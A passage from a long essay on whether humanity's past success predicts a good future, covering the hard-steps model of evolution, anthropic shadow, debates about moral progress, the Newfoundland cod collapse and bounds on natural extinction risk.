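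Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation about four steps in the history of life: the origins of life itself, of complex cells (those with a nucleus), of sexual reproduction and of human intelligence. They assumed that once one step had happened, the chance of the next stayed constant over time. Their prior treated every order of magnitude for the average wait as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10 billion billion years. They also corrected for the fact that we could only observe a history in which every step happened within Earth's lifetime.

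Under this prior, the probability that the four steps had more than a 1 per cent chance of happening in time was 18 per cent before taking the dates into account and 0.03 per cent afterwards. The dates are strong evidence against fast steps, since a step that took a billion years is unlikely to have an average wait of 100 million. But they cannot rule out extremely slow steps, because once a step is much slower than the window allows, making it slower still changes nothing that survivors would see.

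The result therefore depends on how long a wait the prior allows. In a three-step version of the model, the probability that intelligent life had a better than 1 in 10 chance of arising reaches even 10 per cent only if no step is assumed to take more than about 40 billion years on average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that assumption too confident. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who claims to know that the steps were easy. But because the result depends on the prior, a figure like 0.03 per cent should not be taken literally. They also accept that the self-indication assumption would reverse their conclusion.

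In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues ask whether there were any hard steps at all. A step is usually called hard because it happened only once, but they suggest several ways an easy step could look unique. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without leaving a trace. For example, plants and most algae can photosynthesise because an ancient cell absorbed a bacterium. Biologists widely treated this event as unique, but the ancestors of *Paulinella*, an amoeba, did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with half a million species of land plants. If those three had lived and died a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

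The first lineage to take a step may also prevent others from following. It may fill the available niche, or change the environment so much that the step becomes impossible. Life probably began without oxygen, for instance, and photosynthesis later added it to the air.

Mills and colleagues argue that humans arrived late because oxygen built up slowly in the atmosphere. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's level, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history. Complex cells probably could not appear until there was enough oxygen for them either, about 2.2 billion years ago. If so, Carter was wrong to think that nothing could have delayed an easy step.

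This explanation makes the timing less puzzling, but it does not show that the steps were easy. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, it lasts 1.4 billion years. A single hard step within it would happen after 700 million years on average. Humans took 400 million, which would be unsurprising whether the step was hard or easy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried a model in which vertebrates on land, and then intelligence, had to wait for oxygen. This made fast steps more probable, but there was still an over 60 per cent probability that the rates were so low that intelligent life had less than a one in a trillion chance.

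The rise of oxygen could itself have been lucky. Mills and colleagues argue that it may have followed inevitably from photosynthesis, but they accept that this is unknown and do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They suggest testing the model with telescopes. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old enough Earth-like planets if there were no hard steps, and rare if photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was a hard step.

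### Catastrophes that leave no survivors

Life also had to avoid disasters. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo a step. A lineage that took its steps slowly would probably have suffered another disaster before finishing, so the successful histories may be unusually quick. They may also contain unusually few disasters, which would make the world look safer than it is.

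*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates this with a supervolcano. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50 per cent chance of a huge eruption in a certain period, and the inhabitants survive an eruption only one time in ten. About 500 planets have no eruption, and about 50 of the other 500 still have inhabitants afterwards. Of the 550 planets with survivors, 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' histories. If nobody could survive an eruption, no survivor would find evidence of one. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence at all about events that would certainly have killed us. They think the same bias may affect estimates of asteroid impacts, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares.

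Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare, as *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post from 2022, had also denied that the effect should change our estimates. Consider people who have lived through eleven such periods with a single eruption. We can compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period with the hypothesis that it is 1 in 11:

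- Surviving all eleven periods is about 281 times as probable if the chance is 1 in 11.
- Among those who survive, a history with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as probable if the chance is 1 in 2.
- Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 281/3.9, or 72 to 1.

We would get the same 72 to 1 if we ignored survival and counted eruptions like heads in a series of coin tosses. Thomas argues that Ćirković and colleagues focus on the effect that favours the higher rate and neglect the one that favours the lower rate.

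Thomas also imagines a Martian who knows Earth's history but would have existed whatever happened here. She can reasonably conclude from Earth's long survival that fatal eruptions are rare. An Earthling with the same information differs from her only in knowing that he is the Earthling, and Thomas sees no reason why this should lead him to a different estimate.

However, what a Martian can learn from Earth's survival depends on how it came to study Earth. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but he learns little about the diet from this, since he would have found centenarians anyway. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would have been good evidence. Similarly, Earth's survival is good evidence that survival was likely for a Martian who has always watched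 Earth, but weak evidence for one who found Earth by searching a million planets for survivors. It is unclear which Martian we resemble, and the disagreement over this is much the same as the one about Bostrom's planets.

Thomas would rather not make ordinary reasoning about chance depend on any theory of how many observers there are. He expects this to be controversial, but a story by John Leslie supports him. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, yet he should surely suspect that they meant to miss. If Thomas and Leslie are right, Earth's long survival is evidence that fatal disasters are rare, and Bostrom's 900 to 1 may be closer to the truth than 1 to 1.

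For some risks, we can avoid the problem by using other evidence. Astronomers can look for asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, and Ćirković and colleagues agree that such searches now matter more than old craters for estimating the danger. The searches can find an asteroid that will hit us next century whether or not an earlier one nearly wiped us out.

### Replaying evolution

Biologists have also tried to judge how likely the record was by asking what would happen if evolution started again. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould argued that replaying the "tape of life" would almost certainly not produce anything like human intelligence. He explained in *Full House* (1996) why complexity could still have increased. Life began about as simple as it could be, so it had plenty of room to become more complex and almost none to become simpler. Gould compared this to a drunk staggering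 at random between the wall of a bar and the gutter. The drunk isn't heading for the gutter, but he eventually falls into it because the wall blocks him on the other side.

Suppose that 1,000 lineages start with a complexity of zero. At each step, every lineage moves up or down by one at random, except that a lineage at zero stays there instead of moving down. After 100 steps, the average complexity is between 7 and 8, and the maximum is about 30. After 10,000 steps, the average is about 80 and the maximum about 340, but the most common values are still close to zero. Likewise, simple organisms such as bacteria are still by far the most numerous. Anyone who looked only at the most complex lineage would think that something was pushing it upwards.

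Gould's model supports a forecast that the greatest complexity anywhere will keep rising, but not that a particular lineage, such as ours, will become more complex. Away from the wall, a lineage is as likely to become simpler as more complex at each step. The model can be tested by comparing later animals with their ancestors. The biologist Daniel McShea did this for the backbones of several groups of mammals and found no general tendency towards greater complexity. Wright, however, thinks that natural selection does push some lineages that way, and evidence from backbones cannot settle the question for brains.

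Gould had drawn on the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris's work on the Burgess Shale fossils, but Conway Morris came to the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued that evolution keeps finding the same answers because only a few designs work well. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although their last common ancestor had no such eyes. Bats and dolphins both find their way by echoes. Conway Morris inferred that something like humans was almost bound to evolve on a planet like Earth, though he thought such planets might be very rare.

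Such convergence is valuable evidence because the selection effect does not explain it. Our existence may have depended on our own ancestors evolving eyes, but it did not depend on octopuses evolving them. Mills and colleagues cite an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved about 40 times. These cases are not completely independent, since distant relatives share some of the genes that build eyes, but they make it very unlikely that eyes were a fluke.

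Evolution has converged much less on human-like intelligence. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that only one of perhaps 50 billion species had evolved it. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that there might be many routes to intelligence, so evolving it could be likely even if each route was improbable. Crows make tools and octopuses solve problems. Mills and colleagues suggest that other human-like species may have arisen and that our ancestors drove them to extinction. Neanderthals are the obvious example, but they were our close relatives, so they are weak evidence that a separate lineage would have evolved similar intelligence. Australia's mammals evolved in isolation for tens of millions of years and produced close counterparts of wolves and moles, but no species that built cities.

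Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* comes closest to a real replay. In 1988, he started twelve populations from almost identical cells and fed them a small amount of glucose every day. The flasks also contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. All twelve populations became better at growing on glucose, and their cells became larger. But no population evolved the ability to live on citrate for more than 30,000 generations, and by generation 31,500 only one had.

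The mutation might have been a rare one that could have happened to any population at any time, or earlier changes in that population might have made the ability to use citrate easier to evolve. Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples at regular intervals, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could restart the population from different points in its past. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008), they reported no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. Cells from later generations evolved the ability again several times. Some change by about generation 20,000 had evidently made it more likely.

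This supports Gould's view that an outcome can depend on accidents of history. Someone who saw only the successful population, and not the other eleven, might easily have thought the outcome inevitable. But the difficulty of the step also depended on the environment. Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues (2016) grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food and obtained 46 independent citrate-using strains, some within about 12 generations. The step that took one population fifteen years in Lenski's flasks was therefore quick and repeatable under other conditions. Mills and colleagues similarly suggest that a step in the history of life may seem improbable because the right conditions took so long to arrive.

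### Why a likely past is not enough

Even if past success was lucky, future success may not depend on the same luck. Someone who wins a fortune in a lottery does not have to win again to stay rich. Complex cells may have been extraordinarily unlikely to evolve, but they exist now and do not have to evolve again. Luck with asteroids or supervolcanoes is different, because a long future requires continuing to escape them.

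A good record does not guarantee future success even if it was likely, either. A healthy child is almost certain to grow taller every year until the mid-teens and almost certain to stop soon afterwards. The stability condition therefore still needs separate support, and an explanation of why past success was inevitable may even imply that the trend will end. On Mills and colleagues' model, humans could appear once the environment was suitable, and it will one day stop being suitable.

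If our past success was likely, that might even be bad news for our future. Because we see no sign that life has spread across the galaxy, Hanson proposed that some very unlikely step, which he called the Great Filter, prevents it from doing so. Suppose that only one in a billion planets with life ever produces a civilisation that spreads. If 90 per cent of these planets reach our stage, a civilisation at our stage has a 1 in 900 million chance of spreading. If 0.1 per cent do, the chance is 1 in a million. The chance is 900 times lower in the first case because 900 times as many planets reach our stage. Finding traces of ancient life on Mars would likewise be a bad sign for us, because it would suggest that the origin of life was not the filter. How worried we should be depends on whether the galaxy really is empty, and Mills and colleagues note that astronomers have searched very little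 of it.

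## Whether the process shaped the standard by which it is judged

Even if evolution and culture were almost certain to produce a world like ours, anyone who calls that world good relies on a standard that the same two processes helped to form. Natural selection made people love their children and dislike pain. Culture taught many of them to value democracy and religious freedom. According to the circularity objection, people's approval of the result is therefore weak evidence that the processes tend to produce anything valuable. This objection differs from the problem of observation selection effects, which concerns who exists to judge the record rather than the standards they use.

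People's approval of their society can still be evidence that cultural change tends to improve matters, but its strength depends on how thoroughly culture shapes their judgement. Suppose that people would approve with a probability of 0.9 if cultural change tended to improve matters. If it merely taught people to like whatever it produced, and always succeeded, the probability might also be 0.9. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and approval would not be evidence for either hypothesis. If the teaching were less effective and the second probability were 0.6, the ratio would be 1.5, and approval would shift even odds to 3 to 2 in favour of improvement.

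### Values that drift

A simple model shows how history could look like moral progress even if nobody was learning anything. Imagine a society's values as a point on a line. In each generation the point moves at random, left or right with equal probability, and the variance of each move is *s*. The variances of independent moves add up, so the expected squared distance between today's values and those of *k* generations ago is

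*ks*.

If *s* is 1, then nine generations ago the expected squared distance from today's values was 9, four generations ago it was 4, and one generation ago it was 1. People looking back would see their ancestors coming steadily closer to the right views. But the same formula applies to future generations, so the process that seemed to lead to today's values will carry society away from them at the same rate.

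If morality varied along only one line, a real history would be jagged, and society might have passed through today's position long ago before moving away again. But a morality covers many questions. If there are 100 independent questions and each drifts with a variance of 0.01 per generation, the expected squared distance after nine generations is still 9. Unusually large moves on some questions mostly offset unusually small moves on others. The squared distance falls between 7.7 and 10.3 about two times in three, so the approach to today's values looks smooth.

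*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the same point. Modern people got their values from whatever processes produced modern values, so it is "trivial that values have historically trended toward modern values".

The model is an illustration, and real values may not drift. If they do, the direction of change in one century should not predict the direction in the next. People in the past should also dislike our values about as much as we dislike theirs, because the distance between the two sets of values is the same in both directions. Both predictions help test the replies to the circularity objection.

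### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street gave the objection its most general form in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which argues against moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever attitudes anyone has or would have on reflection. Her premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return favours. Creatures that thought the opposite would have left few descendants.

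Natural selection influenced our moral beliefs indirectly, because people don't inherit moral principles. It shaped simpler tendencies, such as a pull towards helping those who have helped us, which chimpanzees seem to share. These tendencies then influenced what people came to believe when they could talk and reflect. Street suggests that if humans had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and our considered moral judgements would have been different.

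A realist has to say how this history is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, natural selection could have led our values to the truth only by luck, just as wind and tides might happen to carry a boat to Bermuda. Street argues that careful reflection would not fix this, because we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, which have the same history.

The realist can instead claim that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths. Street thinks it is simpler to say that believing a favour deserves a return made people return favours, which brought them further help, whether or not the belief was true. The belief worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. By contrast, we can't explain why it helped to believe that a tiger was nearby without mentioning that there often was one.

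Street rejects realism. On one view she describes, what is good for us to do depends on the judgements we would make after reflection. This makes it easier to call the record good, since our considered approval no longer has to match an independent truth. But it gives us no more reason to expect future outcomes to be good. If culture produced the match between our world and our values partly by changing our values, it may go on changing our descendants' values to match their world. Their values would then move away from our own standard, as in the drift model.

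### Liberalisation as evidence of moral truth

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) thinks history is evidence for moral realism. He points to a shift towards liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half now are. Slavery was once common and is now illegal everywhere. He finds similar changes in attitudes to war, torture, execution, colonies, racial segregation and votes for women.

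Huemer argues that natural selection cannot have produced these changes, because they happened too fast. The United States abolished its segregation laws in the 1960s, and no gene for racism disappeared in that decade. He does not think the changes are a random walk either, because they went in the same direction for centuries, affected nearly every society and fit together as parts of one outlook. His explanation is that liberalism is correct and people have slowly discovered this. In each generation, a few people who are slightly less biased than their neighbours persuade them to change their views a little. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once his view had become normal, later reformers could go further.

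Huemer's list contains nine issues. In the drift model, the chance that one issue moves in the same direction in four successive half-centuries is 1 in 8. If the nine issues drifted independently, the chance that all nine did this would be 1 in 8⁹, or about 1 in 134 million. But that figure assumes someone chose the nine in advance. Among 72 drifting issues we should expect nine such trends, and these are the ones a historian of moral change would notice. The issues might also not be independent. If one drifting attitude, perhaps towards authority, affected all nine, the chance would be 1 in 8 again.

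There is other evidence that some of the change had a direction. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, covering 150 ordinary norms about which behaviour is acceptable where, and finds a trend towards permissiveness. Few of these norms are famous moral causes, so the trend is harder to explain as a selective reading of history. Pure drift therefore probably does not explain all of the change. This counts against only one rival to Huemer's explanation, because things other than moral truth could also give change a direction.

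In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Jeroen Hopster (2019) argues that social causes explain the trend better. He points out that the changes affected one another. Campaigners for women's rights borrowed arguments from campaigners for racial equality, and India's independence movement inspired others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together, after a world war they had all experienced. Many societies also industrialised and joined the same trade networks, so they faced similar problems of cooperation. He adds that most reform movements consisted of people demanding their due, which is not what he would expect if small groups of experts were discovering difficult truths.

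Hopster gives reasoning a role too. A dog lover who condemns dog fights but eats factory-farmed meat may have to reconsider one or the other if a friend asks what the difference is. People can extend their concern in this way without detecting any independent moral truth. But consistency can also narrow people's concern, since the dog lover could instead stop objecting to dog fights. Something else must explain why reformers so often won.

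In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson, who also thinks that modern cultures are drifting, argues that changes in national values are mostly due to wealth. One of the two main dimensions on which national values differ closely tracks average income. Countries move along it as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in values. Huemer had objected that the rich aristocrats of the past were not at all liberal. Hanson replies that what is true of rich societies need not be true of rich individuals. For example, rich people save more than poor people in the same country, but rich countries do not save more than poor ones.

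Hanson also uses the random walk against Huemer. A rational person who is 60 per cent confident of something, but expects next year's arguments to raise this to 70 per cent on average, should already be 70 per cent confident. Beliefs that respond perfectly to evidence therefore follow a random walk, so a steady trend counts against perfect learning as well as against drift. Huemer can fairly reply that his reformers are far from perfect and that culture holds them back, but slow moral learning would then look just like a slow response to wealth.

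Wealth is the better-supported explanation because it also predicts which countries will change and when. Huemer might still be right that liberal values are correct, but the trend does little to show it. He compares his trust in a liberal culture to his trust in a culture whose scientists say that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. But a false theory of disease eventually kills patients, even if everyone believes it. There is no similar outside check on a moral theory, so the comparison does not remove the circularity.

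One can also accept that morality has improved without being a moral realist. *Moral Teleology*, a book on moral progress, defends a moderate version of the idea that history has a moral direction, but explains that direction by cultural evolution and rejects a realist account. The direction would then depend on the conditions in which cultures evolve. A trend also does not imply that cultures agree. Surveys of 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022 found that values had diverged, especially on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

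### Whether slavery had to end

The abolition of slavery is Huemer's best example, and historians disagree about how easily it could have failed. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against the slave trade and then slavery as its West Indian colonies became less important to its economy. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. If Drescher is right, Britain gave up something valuable without being forced to by economic decline.

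Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) traces the organised British campaign against slavery, which began in the 1780s, to the American Revolution. Many people in Britain had disapproved of slavery for decades and done nothing. The Revolution made Britons argue about the morality of their empire and gave opposition to slavery a new political value. On this account, the campaign might never have taken off without the Revolution. An empire that still included Virginia and South Carolina would also have had many more slaveholders to resist it.

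Hopster cites a different argument, by the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, that abolitionists could succeed only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. This makes abolition look less accidental, since many countries were developing wage labour. But people don't always adopt an alternative when one exists, and planters in the American South kept their slaves until the South lost the Civil War.

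The number of countries that abolished slavery is weaker evidence than it seems. Huemer gives dates for 49 countries, but Forethought notes that many acted under pressure from Britain. In 1850, for example, Brazil moved to stop the import of slaves after the Royal Navy seized slave ships in its waters. If British pressure accounted for 40 of the 49, those 40 would count as one case, and the list would contain at most ten independent cases. Some cases were clearly independent of British campaigners, above all Haiti, where enslaved people began a revolt in 1791 and won their freedom by fighting.

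Because enslaved people resisted, slavery would probably have ended in some places whatever happened in Britain. Whether it would have become illegal in every country by the end of the twentieth century is much less certain. If a political accident in one empire caused much of this worldwide abolition, then abolition is poor evidence that cultural evolution generally favours good outcomes over profitable practices, even though it is the best example of this happening.

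### Less pain and longer life

Someone who defends the record can use a modest standard, such as less pain, fewer dead children and longer lives, without claiming that liberal values are true. For most of recorded history, about half of all children died before adulthood. Today fewer than one in twenty die before the age of five, a change that a mother in 1300 would have called an improvement as readily as a mother would today.

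Her agreement contradicts the drift model, which predicts that past people would dislike our values as much as we dislike theirs. A medieval bishop would probably be horrified by the decline of religious belief but glad that so many children survive. If he and we both welcome an outcome, a change in values since his time cannot explain our approval. Long before vaccines, people also wanted their children to live, so medical progress did not create the standard we use to praise it. Natural selection did help create that standard, and Street argues that even the badness of pain depends on our attitudes. But the modest standard only has to be stable, and it appears to have been so for a very long time.

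This is the best reply to the circularity objection, but it covers only part of the record and gives little reason to expect people to agree about the future. Forethought argues that people with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. For example, curing malaria is good both on the theory that a good life consists of pleasant experience and on the theory that it consists of getting what one wants. With enough technology, however, the best life on the first theory might be a state of undifferentiated bliss in which a person hardly wants anything, which would have little value on the second.

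The essay compares this to two people who walk away from the same spot in directions that differ by 10 degrees. After 10 metres they are about 1.7 metres apart, and after 100 miles about 17 miles apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, so their views may be close only because they have not gone far. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, reported a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

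Forethought considers several explanations for the convergence on liberal values. It may be a single historical trend that could have gone differently if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may suit industrial economies, in which case they might not survive AI that made human labour worthless. Or global trade may reward societies for conforming. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect further moral progress. Forethought does not rule out a deeper agreement, but thinks it would need something stronger than shared human preferences, such as moral arguments that persuade people from very different starting points.

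### Who counts in the record

If less pain is the standard, there is no obvious reason to count only human pain. In his essay *Nature*, published in 1874, after his death, John Stuart Mill wrote that nearly everything people are hanged or imprisoned for doing to one another is among "nature's every day performances". He argued that nature burns, starves and freezes its victims, so something being natural cannot make it right. He also thought that if anything in the world showed signs of design, it was that so many animals live by tormenting and eating others.

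Charles Darwin was torn about how cruel nature is. In an 1856 letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker, he called its works clumsy, wasteful and "horridly cruel". Yet the *Origin* consoles the reader with the thought that death in nature is usually quick and that animals feel no fear. In 1860 he told the botanist Asa Gray that he could not believe a kind and all-powerful God had designed wasps whose young feed inside living caterpillars. In his autobiography he nevertheless judged that happiness prevails among animals, partly because creatures in constant extreme pain would neglect to reproduce.

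In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng concluded from a mathematical model that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature, because most species produce far more young than can survive. In 2019, he and Zach Groff reported an error in the model. In the corrected version, either suffering or enjoyment can be greater, depending on the species.

The answer is so uncertain because nobody knows when a young fish begins to feel pain, or how to compare its death with an adult's life. Suppose a fish lays 1,000 eggs and two of the young grow up. Let each adult life add 100 units of welfare and each early death subtract 1 unit. The total is 200 − 998 = −798. But if only a tenth of the young that die ever become able to feel anything, the loss falls to about 100 and the total is about +100.

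The last century is easier to judge on its treatment of farm animals. Forethought notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year, almost nine for every person alive. The usual route to moral progress may not be open to these animals. Workers, women and racial minorities won rights largely by organising and speaking for themselves, which farm animals cannot do. If their suffering matters even a modest fraction as much as comparable human suffering, it could outweigh much of the recent improvement in human lives.

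People who count the same individuals can also disagree about what success means. In *Future Human Success*, Desmond (2023) rejects population size and dominance over other species as measures, because endless growth in either would be unsustainable and undesirable. He reports that humans used 13 per cent of the world's plant growth in 1910 and 25 per cent in 2005. This left less for wild animals, which is a loss if their lives were mostly good but might be a gain if they were mostly bad. If additional happy lives make the world better, small families could be a serious loss. Forethought estimates that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman.

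Desmond also describes a standard that many educated people once found obvious. Around 1900, eugenicists saw themselves as progressives. They wanted evolution to produce what Francis Galton called "a highly gifted race of men", judged success by that standard, and supported forced sterilisation to achieve it. Their confidence shows that a culture can teach its most respected thinkers to admire something terrible.

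### Whether they will approve, and whether we should

It is easy to confuse the forecast that later people will approve of their world with the forecast that we have reason to approve of it. The first may well be more likely to be true, because culture tends to teach people to accept the society they grow up in. In Bostrom's scenario of all work and no fun, the workers no longer care about music or love and might be quite satisfied, but their satisfaction would not make the loss of those things acceptable to us.

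The reverse can happen too. Parents today are horrified by levels of child mortality that their ancestors would have envied. People in 2200 might live longer and treat animals far better than we do, but condemn their own society because they expect more of it. Their disapproval would not show that the world had got worse.

We should not always judge a change in values by the values we hold now. A slaveholder in 1750 might have been appalled by a world without slavery, but we don't think he would have had good reason to be. We can also ask how the change came about. If people gave up an old view after learning new facts, hearing from those they had harmed or noticing an inconsistency, we have some reason to take their new view seriously. If they gave it up because a government threatened them, as with Mormon polygamy, the change is much weaker evidence that they were wrong before. This test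 relies on our own ideas about good reasoning, so it cannot satisfy Street's demand for an uncontaminated tool, but it can still distinguish learning from pressure or drift.

Evolution may also have left us badly equipped to judge the distant future. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that natural selection never favoured people who were right about the very long-run effects of their actions, because those effects came too late to help them survive. It concludes that we should have no firm beliefs about which actions make the far future better. One commenter pointed out that the argument also has to assume that our judgement could have become reliable only through such selection. People learned calculus even though nobody's survival depended on it. But mathematicians can check a proof, whereas nobody can yet check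 a judgement about the value of the world in ten thousand years. The argument is therefore a reason to be cautious about both confident optimism and confident despair.

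## Whether the conditions behind the good record still hold

Even a good record that was no fluke and was judged by a sound standard supports a forecast only if whatever produced the good outcomes is still at work. The cod fishery off Newfoundland shows how this stability condition can fail.

For more than four centuries, crews competed to bring Newfoundland cod to market. Those that caught more earned more, and people on both sides of the Atlantic got cheap food. In the 1950s, factory trawlers arrived that could find cod with sonar, net them in deep water and freeze them on board. The annual catch of northern cod peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. It then fell steeply, and in 1992 Canada closed the fishery because so few fish were left. Customers still wanted cod and crews still competed to supply it, but the competing crews now had trawlers that could catch cod faster than the fish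 could breed, which small boats with hooks and lines could not have done.

A process can also fail because its environment changes. If warmer water had driven the cod to spawn where the crews fished, the same nets would have destroyed the next generation. Bostrom's evolutionary disequilibrium and the altered tradeoffs in the human body both involve changes of this kind. The selection criterion can also change. If a fertiliser factory had outbid the fishmongers and paid by weight for the whole catch, the most successful crews would have been those that landed tonnes of young cod. An inspector in 1955 who checked only the water and the buyers would have found nothing wrong, so a check on stability must also cover the power of the process.

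### What a possible change does to a forecast

After 200 good generations, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 201/202, or about 99.5 per cent, that the next will be good. Now add a 1 per cent chance in each generation of a permanent change, after which a good outcome is only as likely as not. The chance of getting through 50 generations without the change is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. The chance of a good outcome 50 generations from now is therefore

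0.605 × 0.995 + 0.395 × 0.5 ≈ 0.80.

Extending the record from 200 good generations to 2,000 would raise the chance of a good outcome by only about a quarter of a percentage point. How far ahead we look matters much more: the chance falls to about 68 per cent after 100 generations and 52 per cent after 300. If we know that conditions have already changed, the chance is 50 per cent however long the record is.

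We can sometimes use the record to estimate how likely such a change is. If the risk had been 1 per cent in every past generation, the probability of 200 good generations in a row would have been about 0.13. With no risk, it would have been close to 1. The record is therefore about 7 times as likely if there was no risk, and someone who started with even odds should end up about 88 per cent sure that there is none. But this works only if the possible cause of the change was already present during those 200 generations, so four centuries of fishing with hooks gave no information about the effects of sonar.

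Waiting for bad results is a slow way to find out whether the conditions have changed. Even after the change, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the next two generations will both be good, and two generations take about fifty years.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

The clearest real case is the risk of human extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to limit how dangerous nature can be. If the extinction rate is *μ* per year, the probability of surviving for *t* years is

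e^(−*μt*).

If the risk of human extinction from natural causes were about 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the 200,000 years they have existed. The true risk is therefore almost certainly lower. A less strict standard, which rules out any rate that would have made our survival less than 10 per cent likely, lowers the upper limit to 1 in 87,000 a year. Applying that standard to the two million years of our genus, *Homo*, gives an upper limit of 1 in 870,000.

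Humanity's record of 200,000 years is evidence against a very high extinction rate, even if only a lucky species could be here to do this calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by assuming that early humans needed some further chance development, such as language, before they could study their own past. If this usually took a million years and extinction usually took a thousand, the few species that survived would have developed unusually fast. They would typically look back on only about a thousand years of history, so a record of 200,000 years would be very unlikely. In this version of the model, even an extremely slow development raises the limit of 1 in 14,000 by only about a fifth.

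The correction would be much larger if no species could develop science in less than about 200,000 years, because then every surviving observer would have a long record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Their limit also fits other evidence, such as *Homo erectus* lasting over 1.7 million years and asteroids more than 5 kilometres wide hitting Earth about once in six million years.

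The stability condition holds for asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, which are no more frequent now than in the Stone Age. But the limit covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, which is 81 of the 200,000 years. Over those 81 years, the one-in-a-million standard rules out only an annual extinction risk above about 1 in 6, and the 10 per cent standard only a risk above about 1 in 36. A technology invented next year would have no record.

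Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the new risks are greater than the natural ones. They take President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war in 1962 were between one in three and even, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. The risk in that year would then have been more than four times their most cautious limit. One in a thousand is a guess, but even at one in ten thousand the risk would have exceeded 1 in 87,000.

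Modern conditions have changed some old dangers. A natural disease that once would have killed a few isolated groups could now travel by aeroplane. The past record still helps a little in judging such dangers. Anyone who thinks that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to claim that these changes have made it at least 14 times, and perhaps 870 times, as dangerous.

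### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are inventions with mixed effects. A black ball is an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it, unless something unusual prevents this. Bostrom and van der Merwe write in *How vulnerable is the world?* that most of the balls so far have been beneficial. None has been black, but people cannot put a drawn ball back.

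Bostrom's examples of black balls include laboratory tools that would let anyone with basic training in biology kill millions, and a profitable industrial process that does terrible damage worldwide and is hard to regulate. He also argues that we were lucky with nuclear weapons, because they need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to make that in practice only states have done it. If a battery, some metal and a piece of glass had been enough, anybody with a grudge could have destroyed a city. The physicists who discovered nuclear fission had no way of knowing beforehand whether such weapons would be easy or hard to make.

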